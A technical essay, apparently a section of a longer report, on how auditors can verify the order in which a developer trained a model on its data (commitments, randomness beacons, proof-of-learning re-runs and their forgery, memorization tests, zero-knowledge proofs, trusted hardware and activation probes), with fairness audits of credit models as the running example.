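2. She registers a hash of all this, the commitment $C$, with several independent servers, and names a future beacon value.
3. When that value $R$ appears, anyone can compute the seed, $H(C\circ R)$.
4. She trains the model and later shows the auditor the data and code. The auditor checks them against $C$ and recomputes the order.

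Editing a record before registration no longer helps, because she doesn't know $R$. If she edits one afterwards, the data no longer match $C$.

The main protocol of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues works the same way. The developer publishes the sorted hashes of her data, and a public source of random bits then sets the order. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also requires the developer to commit to the data and initial weights before a sampler draws the batches. The sampler can use a public seed, or keep the batches secret and prove that every record in them belongs to the committed data. Secret batches would suit differentially private training, because a public order would reveal which batch contained a given person's record.

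Public randomness also makes it harder to imitate one batch with another. Someone who can pick any 128 of 50,000 records can choose from more than $10^{385}$ batches. If a public value determines the order, they can choose only from the 391 batches in each epoch. *zkUnlearner* (2025) argues that this makes forging a batch far less likely to succeed, but does not estimate how likely success remains.

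Some systems for training on other people's computers already take the choice of data away from participants. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the seed for the batches comes from the previous block of a blockchain. A participant who has secretly trained a model in advance must train again, because the old run used the wrong order. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning on computers around the world. Each computer's seed was its address multiplied by the step number, plus the number of submissions it had already made for that step. This stopped participants from picking easy problems, and the organisers could verify the selection by repeating it. But every part of the formula is predictable, so a participant who could create new addresses freely could search for one that led to easy problems.

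Even with a beacon, a developer can register fifty slightly different commitments and keep the one whose order she prefers. Karamuk and colleagues calculate how much repeated attempts help in their own setting, where a beacon selects items for inspection. If ten of 1,000 items are bad and the beacon selects 100, the holder of the items escapes detection 35% of the time with one attempt and 88% of the time with five secret attempts.

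Their remedy is to allow only one commitment under a name agreed in advance. After the draw, the auditor queries every required server for what the developer registered under that name. If she registered a commitment but can't produce the complete evidence for it, she fails the audit, so she can't quietly abandon a draw she dislikes. However, an honest developer also fails if a server breaks down at the wrong moment.

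An outsider still has to trust that any colluding beacon operators were too few to control the value, and that at least one required server recorded the registration honestly. Each name must also be tied to an accountable person or company, because anyone can create new signing keys for free. For a credit model, a regulator could give each licensed lender one name per model.

### Drawing the seed jointly

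A developer and an auditor can also create the random value themselves. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) reports a related idea that Ed Felten proposed for airport security. Before the checkpoint opens, the authority commits to a secret random value, as if sealing it in an envelope. At the end of the day, the public can open the envelope and check that the authority really selected travellers at random. A developer shouldn't choose the secret value alone, however, since she could try a million values before sealing one. A joint draw avoids this:

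1. The developer registers her commitment $C$ to the data, code and settings.
2. The auditor picks a long random number $A$ and sends its hash.
3. The developer picks a random number $B$ and sends it openly.
4. The auditor reveals $A$, and the developer checks it against the hash.
5. Both compute the seed, $H(C\circ A\circ B)$.

The developer has to choose $B$ without knowing $A$, and the auditor can't change $A$ after seeing $B$. The seed is therefore random if either of them chose at random. The number $A$ must be long, because otherwise the developer could find it by hashing every possible value.

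The auditor learns the seed first and could refuse to reveal $A$, which would force a new draw. a16z crypto's *public randomness and randomness beacons* describes a way to prevent this that Arjen Lenstra and Benjamin Wesolowski proposed in 2015. Everyone publishes a number openly, and a deliberately slow calculation combines the numbers. If the calculation takes longer than the time allowed for contributions, nobody can work out before the deadline which number would produce a favourable result. Since no numbers are kept secret, nobody can spoil the draw by refusing to reveal one.

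A joint draw is enough to convince an auditor, but it is less convincing to the public, because a developer and an auditor who collude can agree on any seed and then write down numbers that appear to produce it. A regulator who wants rejected applicants to be able to check the draw should use a public beacon.

### Unreported runs, restarts and stopping points

Fixing the data-order seed doesn't prevent the developer from training many models. She can keep the order, change the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.1001 or use different initial weights, and get a somewhat different gap each time. The commitment therefore has to cover every setting and every seed.

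A developer's private trials before registration do little harm. They can help her find data and settings that give a small gap on average, which is what an honest developer should want. But a lucky shuffle in one trial won't carry over to the new seed. Trials after registration matter only if she can release a model from one of them in place of the registered model.

Showing that no other runs took place is much harder. To detect undisclosed runs, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that specialised chips occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would then have to supply a training record that explained each snapshot. The proposal covers only large runs in data centres and deliberately excludes small ones on consumer hardware, so a lender could still train hundreds of networks as small as those of Ganesh and colleagues unnoticed.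 For models of this size, a more practical rule is that the lender may use only the registered model and must explain every registration that did not lead to a release.

American law may encourage developers to search for less discriminatory models, and registration can also accommodate this search. The developer commits in advance to the models she will train (say, 50, with the seeds $H(s\circ 1)$ to $H(s\circ 50)$), the rule for choosing among them, and the fresh data on which she will test the chosen model. She then reports all 50 results, so that nobody mistakes the best one for a typical one.

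The stopping point matters as much as the seed, since a developer who can choose among the last fifty epochs of one run may achieve about as much as one who can choose among fifty seeds. The simplest solution is to name the final update in advance. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026), for example, evaluates one method after 2,628 updates and two others after 21,140, rather than choosing among saved models by their validation scores. A developer who prefers to stop when the validation loss no longer improves can commit to that rule instead, as long as she specifies the validation records and the exact condition.

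If a crashed job restarts with a new order, the developer can keep crashing it on purpose until she likes the result. Fifty attempts at the last epoch of a 300-epoch run would take only a sixth as much compute as the full run. Deriving each new seed from the old one and the restart number doesn't prevent this, because each restart still produces a new order. The job should instead resume the same order at the record where it stopped. This is easy if the software computes the whole permutation from the seed, because then it needs to save only the epoch and the position.

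Finally, the training code may not use the agreed seed, either by accident or by design. For instance, a developer who sets the agreed seed everywhere except in PyTorch's DistributedSampler still trains in the order that seed 0 produces. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) lists predictable randomness and altered sampling among the ways a company might depart from the private training procedure it has declared. An auditor who reads the committed code may notice such a fault in the developer's own program, but an attacker who has altered the underlying framework can replace the shuffle without changing that program. A developer can also commit to correct code and then run different code.

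## Checking that the recorded order was the one used

A developer can agree on an order in advance, keep a log that matches it, and still train in a different order. An auditor therefore needs evidence that links the log to the final weights. Most methods start from a training transcript, which the developer hands over after training. It contains the data in the order she says she used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints she saved. The auditor then tests whether training on each stretch of data would turn one checkpoint into the next.

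### Re-running stretches of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed this kind of check in *Proof-of-Learning*, mainly to settle who owns a stolen model and to verify work done on other people's computers. The developer saves a checkpoint every $k$ updates and logs which records went into each batch, with a hash of their contents. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains for $k$ updates on the logged batches and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. The developer can keep the data private until the auditor asks for particular batches, because the hashes would reveal whether any records had been swapped in the meantime.

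Because of rounding differences on graphics processors, the two sets of weights rarely match exactly, even when everybody is honest. The auditor therefore has to decide how large a mismatch she will tolerate. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud measure it relative to how far the weights moved. If $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are successive checkpoints and $\hat W_i$ is the auditor's own result, the normalised reproduction error is

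$$e_i = \frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\right)}$$

If both runs move the weights 10 units and end up 0.5 apart, the error is 0.05. A perfect match gives 0, and the error cannot exceed 2.

Jia and colleagues instead measured error relative to the distance between two models that start from different weights and train in different orders. An error of 1 means the re-run is no closer to the original than an unrelated model would be. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or 78,000 updates, and then repeated the training with the same initial weights and batches.

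| What they re-ran | Error |
|---|---|
| One update at a time | 0.001 |
| The whole run in one go | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with PyTorch's deterministic operations | 0.569 |

Over a whole run, rounding differences alone moved the weights almost as far as a new order and new initial weights would have. The deterministic operations reduced the error, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. With ResNet-50 they did not reduce the error at all. The auditor therefore has to check the run in short stretches. Saving one checkpoint per epoch kept the error well below 1, and many developers already do this.

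An error well below 1 shows that the checkpoints belong to the same run, but not that the batches were used in the recorded order. Training on the right batches in the wrong order may produce almost the same weights. In the toy model with two groups, suppose that the weight starts at 5 and the learning rate is 0.01. Training on A then B takes it to 4.9004, and B then A takes it to 4.9006. The two results differ by only 0.2% of the distance the weight moved, so an auditor who tolerates a 5% error would accept either order.

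To find out what her test can distinguish, the auditor re-runs one stretch of training several times in the logged order, then several times with the same batches in other orders. If the two sets of errors overlap, she can't verify the sequence inside a stretch of that length and needs checkpoints closer together. With a checkpoint after every update, the checkpoints determine the sequence, and she only has to confirm which records were in each batch.

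That is practical for small networks. A network with 10,000 weights takes up 40 kilobytes, so saving it after each of 321,000 updates, the length of the main runs by Ganesh and colleagues, would take about 13 gigabytes. For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights at two bytes each and 143,000 updates, doing the same would take about 3.4 petabytes.

Re-running everything takes as much compute as the original training, so Jia and colleagues have the auditor check only the few largest updates in each epoch. They argue that honest updates tend to be small and that a forger would need some large ones. If the auditor re-runs a tenth of every epoch, the check takes a tenth of the training compute. It also exposes much of the data to her, since re-running even a random 1% of each epoch would show her about 87% of the records after 200 epochs.

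Re-running randomly chosen stretches of training works well against a developer who cheated throughout, but it can easily miss one who cheated once. If she changed the order in one of 300 epochs, an auditor who re-runs 15 epochs at random has a 5% chance of picking it. An auditor who worries about gaps between groups should therefore always re-run the final stretch, where a skewed order has the most effect.

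### Forged transcripts

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a transcript for a stolen model would take at least as much computation as training one honestly. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) disputed this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. One of their ideas was to doctor the training images so that a single update would reach the stolen weights, but they never got it to work. Neither did Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who re-examined the attacks in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and an update to ResNet-20 has about 270,000, so doctored images can produce only a tiny share of all possible updates.

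Their other, more practical idea was for the forger to draw a straight line from some starting weights to the stolen ones and save points along it as checkpoints. She then alters the data so that the gradients are almost zero. When the auditor re-runs the training from one checkpoint to the next, the weights hardly move, but the checkpoints are so close together that the result is still within the tolerance of the next one. For example, if the tolerance is 0.1 and the checkpoints are 0.05 apart, a re-run passes even if it leaves the weights unchanged.

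Fang and colleagues, who included several inventors of the original scheme, found that this forgery depended on lax settings. Zhang and colleagues had allowed a 10% error over 100 updates, and the attack failed when Fang and colleagues reduced these to 1% and 10 updates. But they also built attacks of their own that worked across different settings with a fraction of the computation. Rounding noise varies with the hardware, the software and the stage of training, so any fixed tolerance is too loose in some cases. Checking only the largest updates also lets a forger make those updates genuine and invent the rest.

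Their improved rule compares the recorded update $g$ with the reproduced update $g'$ and accepts the stretch only if

$$\lVert g - g'\rVert < \min\left(\lVert g\rVert, \lVert g'\rVert\right)$$

The two updates then point less than 60 degrees apart, because the shortest side of a triangle faces its smallest angle. The straight-line forgery fails, since $g'$ is nearly zero. The rule stopped every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop future ones. They concluded that such a proof would require a better theory of how deep networks train. Two years later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed an attack-resistant version of the scheme as unsolved. A 60-degree limit is also far too loose for checking order, since the wrong sequence in the toy example would pass easily.

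Unlike the forger in this literature, a biased lender isn't trying to save computation. She has already trained the model and has all the genuine checkpoints, so she needs only an innocent account of how she got from each checkpoint to the next. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a way to forge such an account after training, which is to keep the checkpoints and replace the records in the log with others that produce almost the same updates. Shumailov and colleagues used the same trick during training to imitate a poisoned batch. An auditor who re-runs the forged log will get results within the allowed tolerance and accept it. According to Choi and colleagues, researchers have forged transcripts in this way for small networks.

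Such a log would be hardest to detect if the lender could list any records she liked. On its own, re-running the training shows only that the logged batches could have produced the checkpoints, and other batches might have produced them too. Re-running is much stronger evidence when the order was agreed beforehand, because the lender can't then choose which records to list.

The auditor would need no tolerance if re-running the training gave identical results down to the last bit. Comparing hashes of the weights would then be enough, since the hashes would almost certainly differ even if only two batches had been swapped. The review *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes systems that work towards this by removing the differences that hardware introduces. Several parties run the same computation, and the result is reliable as long as one of them is honest. If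 two runs disagree, a referee can search for the first update where they differ by repeatedly halving the interval. For 321,000 updates this takes 19 comparisons, after which the referee re-runs a single update.

Someone still has to repeat the whole training, as *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out, and everyone who repeats it needs the data. This is a serious obstacle for a large language model, but retraining a credit model with one hidden layer costs little. A regulator who can already see the applicants' records has little reason to accept a weaker check.

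### Testing what the model has just memorized

Choi and colleagues developed a cheaper test that needs no retraining. A network fits its training records slightly better than comparable records it has never seen, and the advantage is greatest just after it has trained on them. For a record $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they define a memorization score

$$M(d,W) = \text{average validation loss at } W \;-\; \text{loss on } d \text{ at } W$$

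and look at how much it jumps over stretch $i$:

$$\Delta_M(d,i) = M(d,W_i) - M(d,W_{i-1})$$

Suppose the average validation loss falls from 3.25 to 3.20 during a stretch of training, while the loss on one record falls from 3.30 to 3.00. The score rises by 0.25, from −0.05 to 0.20. Comparing the record's loss with the validation loss removes the model's general improvement from the score.

A first-order calculation for plain SGD shows where the jump comes from. An update on a batch of $n$ records moves the weights by $-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_j g_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient for record $j$. This changes the loss on record $d$, which is in the batch, by about

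$$-\frac{\eta}{n}\left(\lVert g_d\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq d} g_d\cdot g_j\right)$$

The formula for a validation record has only terms like those in the sum, which describe what the record has in common with the batch. A training record also has the term $\lVert g_d\rVert^2$, which is never negative. Later updates come from other records and gradually remove this advantage. The formula also suggests that the jump will shrink when the learning rate falls, and Choi and colleagues found a weaker effect near the end of training.

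In their main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 updates on web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, memorization of each stretch of data was highest at the first checkpoint after it. The pattern appeared in both epochs of a two-epoch run with a new shuffle for each. When the researchers compared the checkpoints with a random order that the model had not trained on, the pattern disappeared.

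They used this pattern to test the recorded order. The auditor samples records that the log places in one stretch of training and counts how many have a jump above the median for the whole training set. If the log were unrelated to the real order, about half would. In a sample of 200, the expected count would be 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a count of 130 would be very strong evidence that the log isn't an unrelated shuffle. The test can therefore catch a developer who trains on an arranged order and then submits a freshly shuffled list.

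The test is much less sensitive to partial lies. Suppose that 65% of records in an honest stretch have jumps above the median, and that the developer moved a tenth of the records in from elsewhere. The share would fall to about 63.5%. The auditor would need roughly 9,100 records from the stretch to detect that difference at three standard deviations, and she would also have to know that an honest run gives 65%.

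A related calculation limits how much of the claimed data the developer could have skipped. The auditor finds the jump that only the lowest 10% of validation records fall below. If the developer secretly left out a share $\kappa$ of the claimed records, those records should behave like validation records, so at least $0.1\,\kappa$ of the claimed records should fall below that mark. Turning this round, if a share $f$ of them does, then

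$$\kappa \le \frac{f}{0.1}$$

If 1% of the claimed records fall below the mark, she skipped at most 10%. The bound is an estimate from a sample, and a high value doesn't prove that she skipped anything. It tells the auditor which stretch to re-run. (A record that the model really saw in a different stretch should look much like a skipped one, so the same bound can limit how many records she moved.)

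For GPT-2 the bound was tight. Using 1% of the data, it consistently distinguished honestly reported stretches from ones with as little as 5% of the records missing. It also worked for Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, but not for the one with 70 million. In the last 18 checkpoints of the smallest model, the jumps for training records overlapped closely with those for validation records, while in the largest model the effect remained clear to the end. These results seem to conflict with the finding by Biderman and colleagues that a sequence's position in training doesn't affect whether Pythia memorizes it. But Biderman and colleagues counted sequences that the model could recite, whereas these tests detect small differences in average loss.

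#### What it costs and what it misses

The test takes little compute because it only computes losses. The auditor evaluates 1% of the training records at two checkpoints, and the same number each of validation records and random training records at one checkpoint. That is four evaluations per record in the 1% sample. Each takes about a third of the compute of a training step, so the total is $4 \times 0.01/3$, or 1.3% of the original training compute. Re-running one of GPT-2's 18 stretches to follow up a suspicion would add another 5.6%.

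This saving makes the test less precise. It can show whether a record was used between two checkpoints, but not where in that stretch it came or which records shared its batch. Choi and colleagues require at least two checkpoints per epoch, because with only one, every record belongs to the same stretch. In the GPT-2 experiment, a stretch was 1,000 batches long. Ganesh and colleagues changed the gap between groups using at most the final 200 batches, so a developer could choose the order of all the records within a 1,000-batch stretch and still pass the test. More frequent checkpoints would help, but lowering the learning rate towards the end of training weakens the signal there, where the auditor most needs it.

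Choi and colleagues tested only language models, and they expect that models trained for many epochs on less data will need an adjusted test. Networks trained for 300 epochs to predict income are such models, but re-running their training takes so little compute that the auditor hardly needs a substitute for it.

The test catches some forgeries that re-running might miss by chance. In one such forgery, the developer reports the first half of one run and the second half of another, hiding what the second run learned in its early epochs. The weights jump abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints show no sign of having memorized the data reported before it. If she disguises the jump by inventing checkpoints along a straight line between the two runs, those checkpoints fail the test because they haven't memorized the data they supposedly just trained on.

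The memorization test can't detect data that the developer leaves out of the transcript, since the auditor doesn't know which records to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more web text to one stretch, or 5% of computer code, the test did not detect it. However, the weights moved unusually far in those stretches, and re-running them exposed the additions. A developer might escape both checks by lying about the learning rate to disguise a large change, or by editing the weights slightly by hand. A modest addition in only a few stretches would probably escape both too. A few dozen extra batches of poor women who defaulted, added shortly before the end of training, would be such an addition, which is another reason to re-run the final stretch whatever the results of the tests that need less compute.

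### Proving each update cryptographically

All these checks require the auditor to see the data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that she carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. She first publishes commitments to the data and the weights. Then, for every update, she proves that the new weights follow from the old ones and the batch. Checking a proof takes seconds or less, but producing it takes far longer than the update itself.

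Progress has still been quick. According to *VeriLoRA* (2025), an early system, VeriML, proved only a random sample of updates, and only for linear and shallow models. Later systems, zkDL and Kaizen, covered deep networks. *VeriLoRA* extends the method to large language models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. The table combines figures from *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), Liang and colleagues, and Xia and colleagues.

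| System | What it trains | Time to prove one update |
|---|---|---|
| zkDL | A network with 10 million parameters, in batches of 64 | Under a second |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image network | About 15 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | A LoRA add-on to a language model | 17 to 31 seconds |
| *VeriLoRA* | A LoRA add-on to models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |

The systems use different hardware and security levels, so the times are only a rough guide. Proving a run of 321,000 updates would take nearly four days at one second per update, and nine years at 15 minutes per update. Proving an update with *VeriLoRA* takes about a thousand times as long as performing it, or between 34 and 69 hours for a short fine-tuning run of 1,000 updates. The largest model in the review by Xia and colleagues for which anyone has proved training updates is the 13-billion-parameter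 model used with *VeriLoRA*. None of these studies proved the full training of a model that size from scratch.

A developer can prove that each update was correct for some batch from the committed data and still have picked the batches herself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* prevents this by including the sampler in what it proves. Each proof also contains hashes of the weights before and after the update. The second hash has to match the first hash in the next proof, so the developer can't drop an update or change the sequence afterwards. The system combines the proofs for each epoch, then for the whole run, into one that the verifier can check in under 0.2 seconds.

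Even this proof is approximate, because cryptographic systems work with whole numbers and so prove a rounded version of the training. This system accepts gradients within an approved margin, but a forger gains little from that margin when the seed determines every batch.

Liang and colleagues prove how the finished model performs instead of how it was trained, which avoids the computation needed to prove updates. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks the test data, and the developer proves how the model performs on that data. The measure of performance can be the difference in loss between two groups. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the parts of the calculation that they measured took 131 seconds to prove, regardless of how long the training had lasted. The proof doesn't show the order of the training data. For a regulator who cares mainly about how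 a model treats applicants today, it may still be more useful than a proof of training, because it tests the outcome directly and the developer can't tune the model to the test.

A developer can also use proofs to answer questions about the data. In ZkAudit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, she first proves that training on the committed data produced the committed weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that auditors can later ask her to compute any function of the data and weights and prove the result. If the commitment includes each applicant's ethnic group, an auditor could find out how many minority records were in the final batches without learning any individual's ethnicity. That would suit European rules that keep such data from outsiders.

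### Relying on the hardware

Trusted hardware offers a faster check. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a statement of which program ran there. If that program draws the batches from the agreed seed and hashes every record as it reaches the network, the signature ties the order to the weights with little extra overhead. Xia and colleagues note that the auditor has to trust both the manufacturer and the design of the protected area. The auditor should also read the program closely, because if the sampler runs outside the protected area, the signature shows only that the model trained correctly on whatever batches arrived.

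Shavit's proposal for chips that log snapshots of the weights would also help, because a developer can write a false transcript after training but can't change what the chip stored during it. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. A snapshot taken while the developer was secretly training in an arranged order would contradict a false checkpoint for that point in training, but occasional snapshots could easily miss a few hundred batches. The design also depends on security features that many chips already in use lack. Shavit presented it in 2023 as a list of problems still to be solved.

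### Reading the order from the finished model

Sometimes an auditor has only the finished weights, without any checkpoints. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found in *Fresh in memory* that a language model can carry traces of when it learned something. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts, one after the other. The facts were about 16,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with made-up aliases so the model couldn't draw on what it had learned about them earlier.

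They then asked the model about the aliases and recorded its activations, the internal values a network computes while producing an answer. The average activations for the six sets lay along a line in the exact order in which the model had been trained on them. A simple classifier, called a probe, could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with more than 90% accuracy, even for people left out of the probe's training data. When the researchers mixed all six sets from the start of the model's training, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing.

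The trace remained after another 30 epochs on all the data in mixed order, when the probe was still right about 63% of the time. If a developer hid a skewed start by following it with many epochs of properly shuffled data, tests of the final batches couldn't reveal it. A check of this kind might, though it wouldn't show whether the skewed start had harmed anyone.

This method would be hard to use in an audit for several reasons. The probe needs examples whose place in the order the auditor already knows. Its output depends on the amount of training as well as the timing, since a set used for 15 epochs instead of five looked more recent. The six sets were trained on in long, separate blocks, and a skew of a few hundred batches in an otherwise shuffled run would leave a much fainter trace. The researchers could tell which of two training stages had included a particular question with only about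 60% accuracy, and the signal disappeared after mixed training.

The probe is harder to use in a fairness audit, where the groups differ in more than timing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues divided similar people into arbitrary sets, so little besides timing distinguished them. In a credit data set, men's and women's records differ even if the developer didn't separate them during training, so a probe that tells them apart may be detecting sex instead of recency. An auditor would have to compare early and late members of the same group, which she can do only if she has a log to test. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also studied only fine-tuned language models of up to 8 billion parameters, and leave open whether other kinds of network contain such traces.

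An auditor with the log and the final weights can run a simpler check. Memorization fades after its peak, so records near the end of the log should on average have slightly higher scores than comparable records near the start. If they don't, there is reason to examine the log more closely. None of these studies tested how well this works with a single checkpoint, and a low final learning rate would shrink the difference.

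The table sets out what an auditor can learn about the order from each method.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Extra computation | What it can establish about the order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running stretches | Transcript, data and similar hardware | The share of training she repeats | The logged batches lead from one checkpoint to the next | Substitute batches or a changed sequence may fall within the tolerance |
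| Exact re-execution | All data and code, and software that gives identical results | At least one full training run | The whole sequence, batch by batch | Hard to achieve on graphics processors and costly for large models |
| Memorization tests | Transcript with at least two checkpoints per epoch | From 1.3% of training | Most records were used in the stretch the log gives | Blind to order inside a stretch and to unlisted data |
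| Proof of every update, including the sampler | Commitments and the proof | Far more than the training itself | Every batch came from the agreed draw | Too slow for training large models from scratch |
| Proof of the finished model's results | A commitment to the weights | About two minutes for the parts measured at 13 billion parameters | Nothing, but it can measure a gap between groups | Doesn't explain where the gap came from |
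| Trusted hardware | A signed statement and the program | Little | The approved program ran, with its sampler if that was inside | Relies on the manufacturer |
| Probes of activations | Final weights and examples of known timing | Little | Roughly whether a large block came early or late | Can mistake differences between groups for differences in timing |
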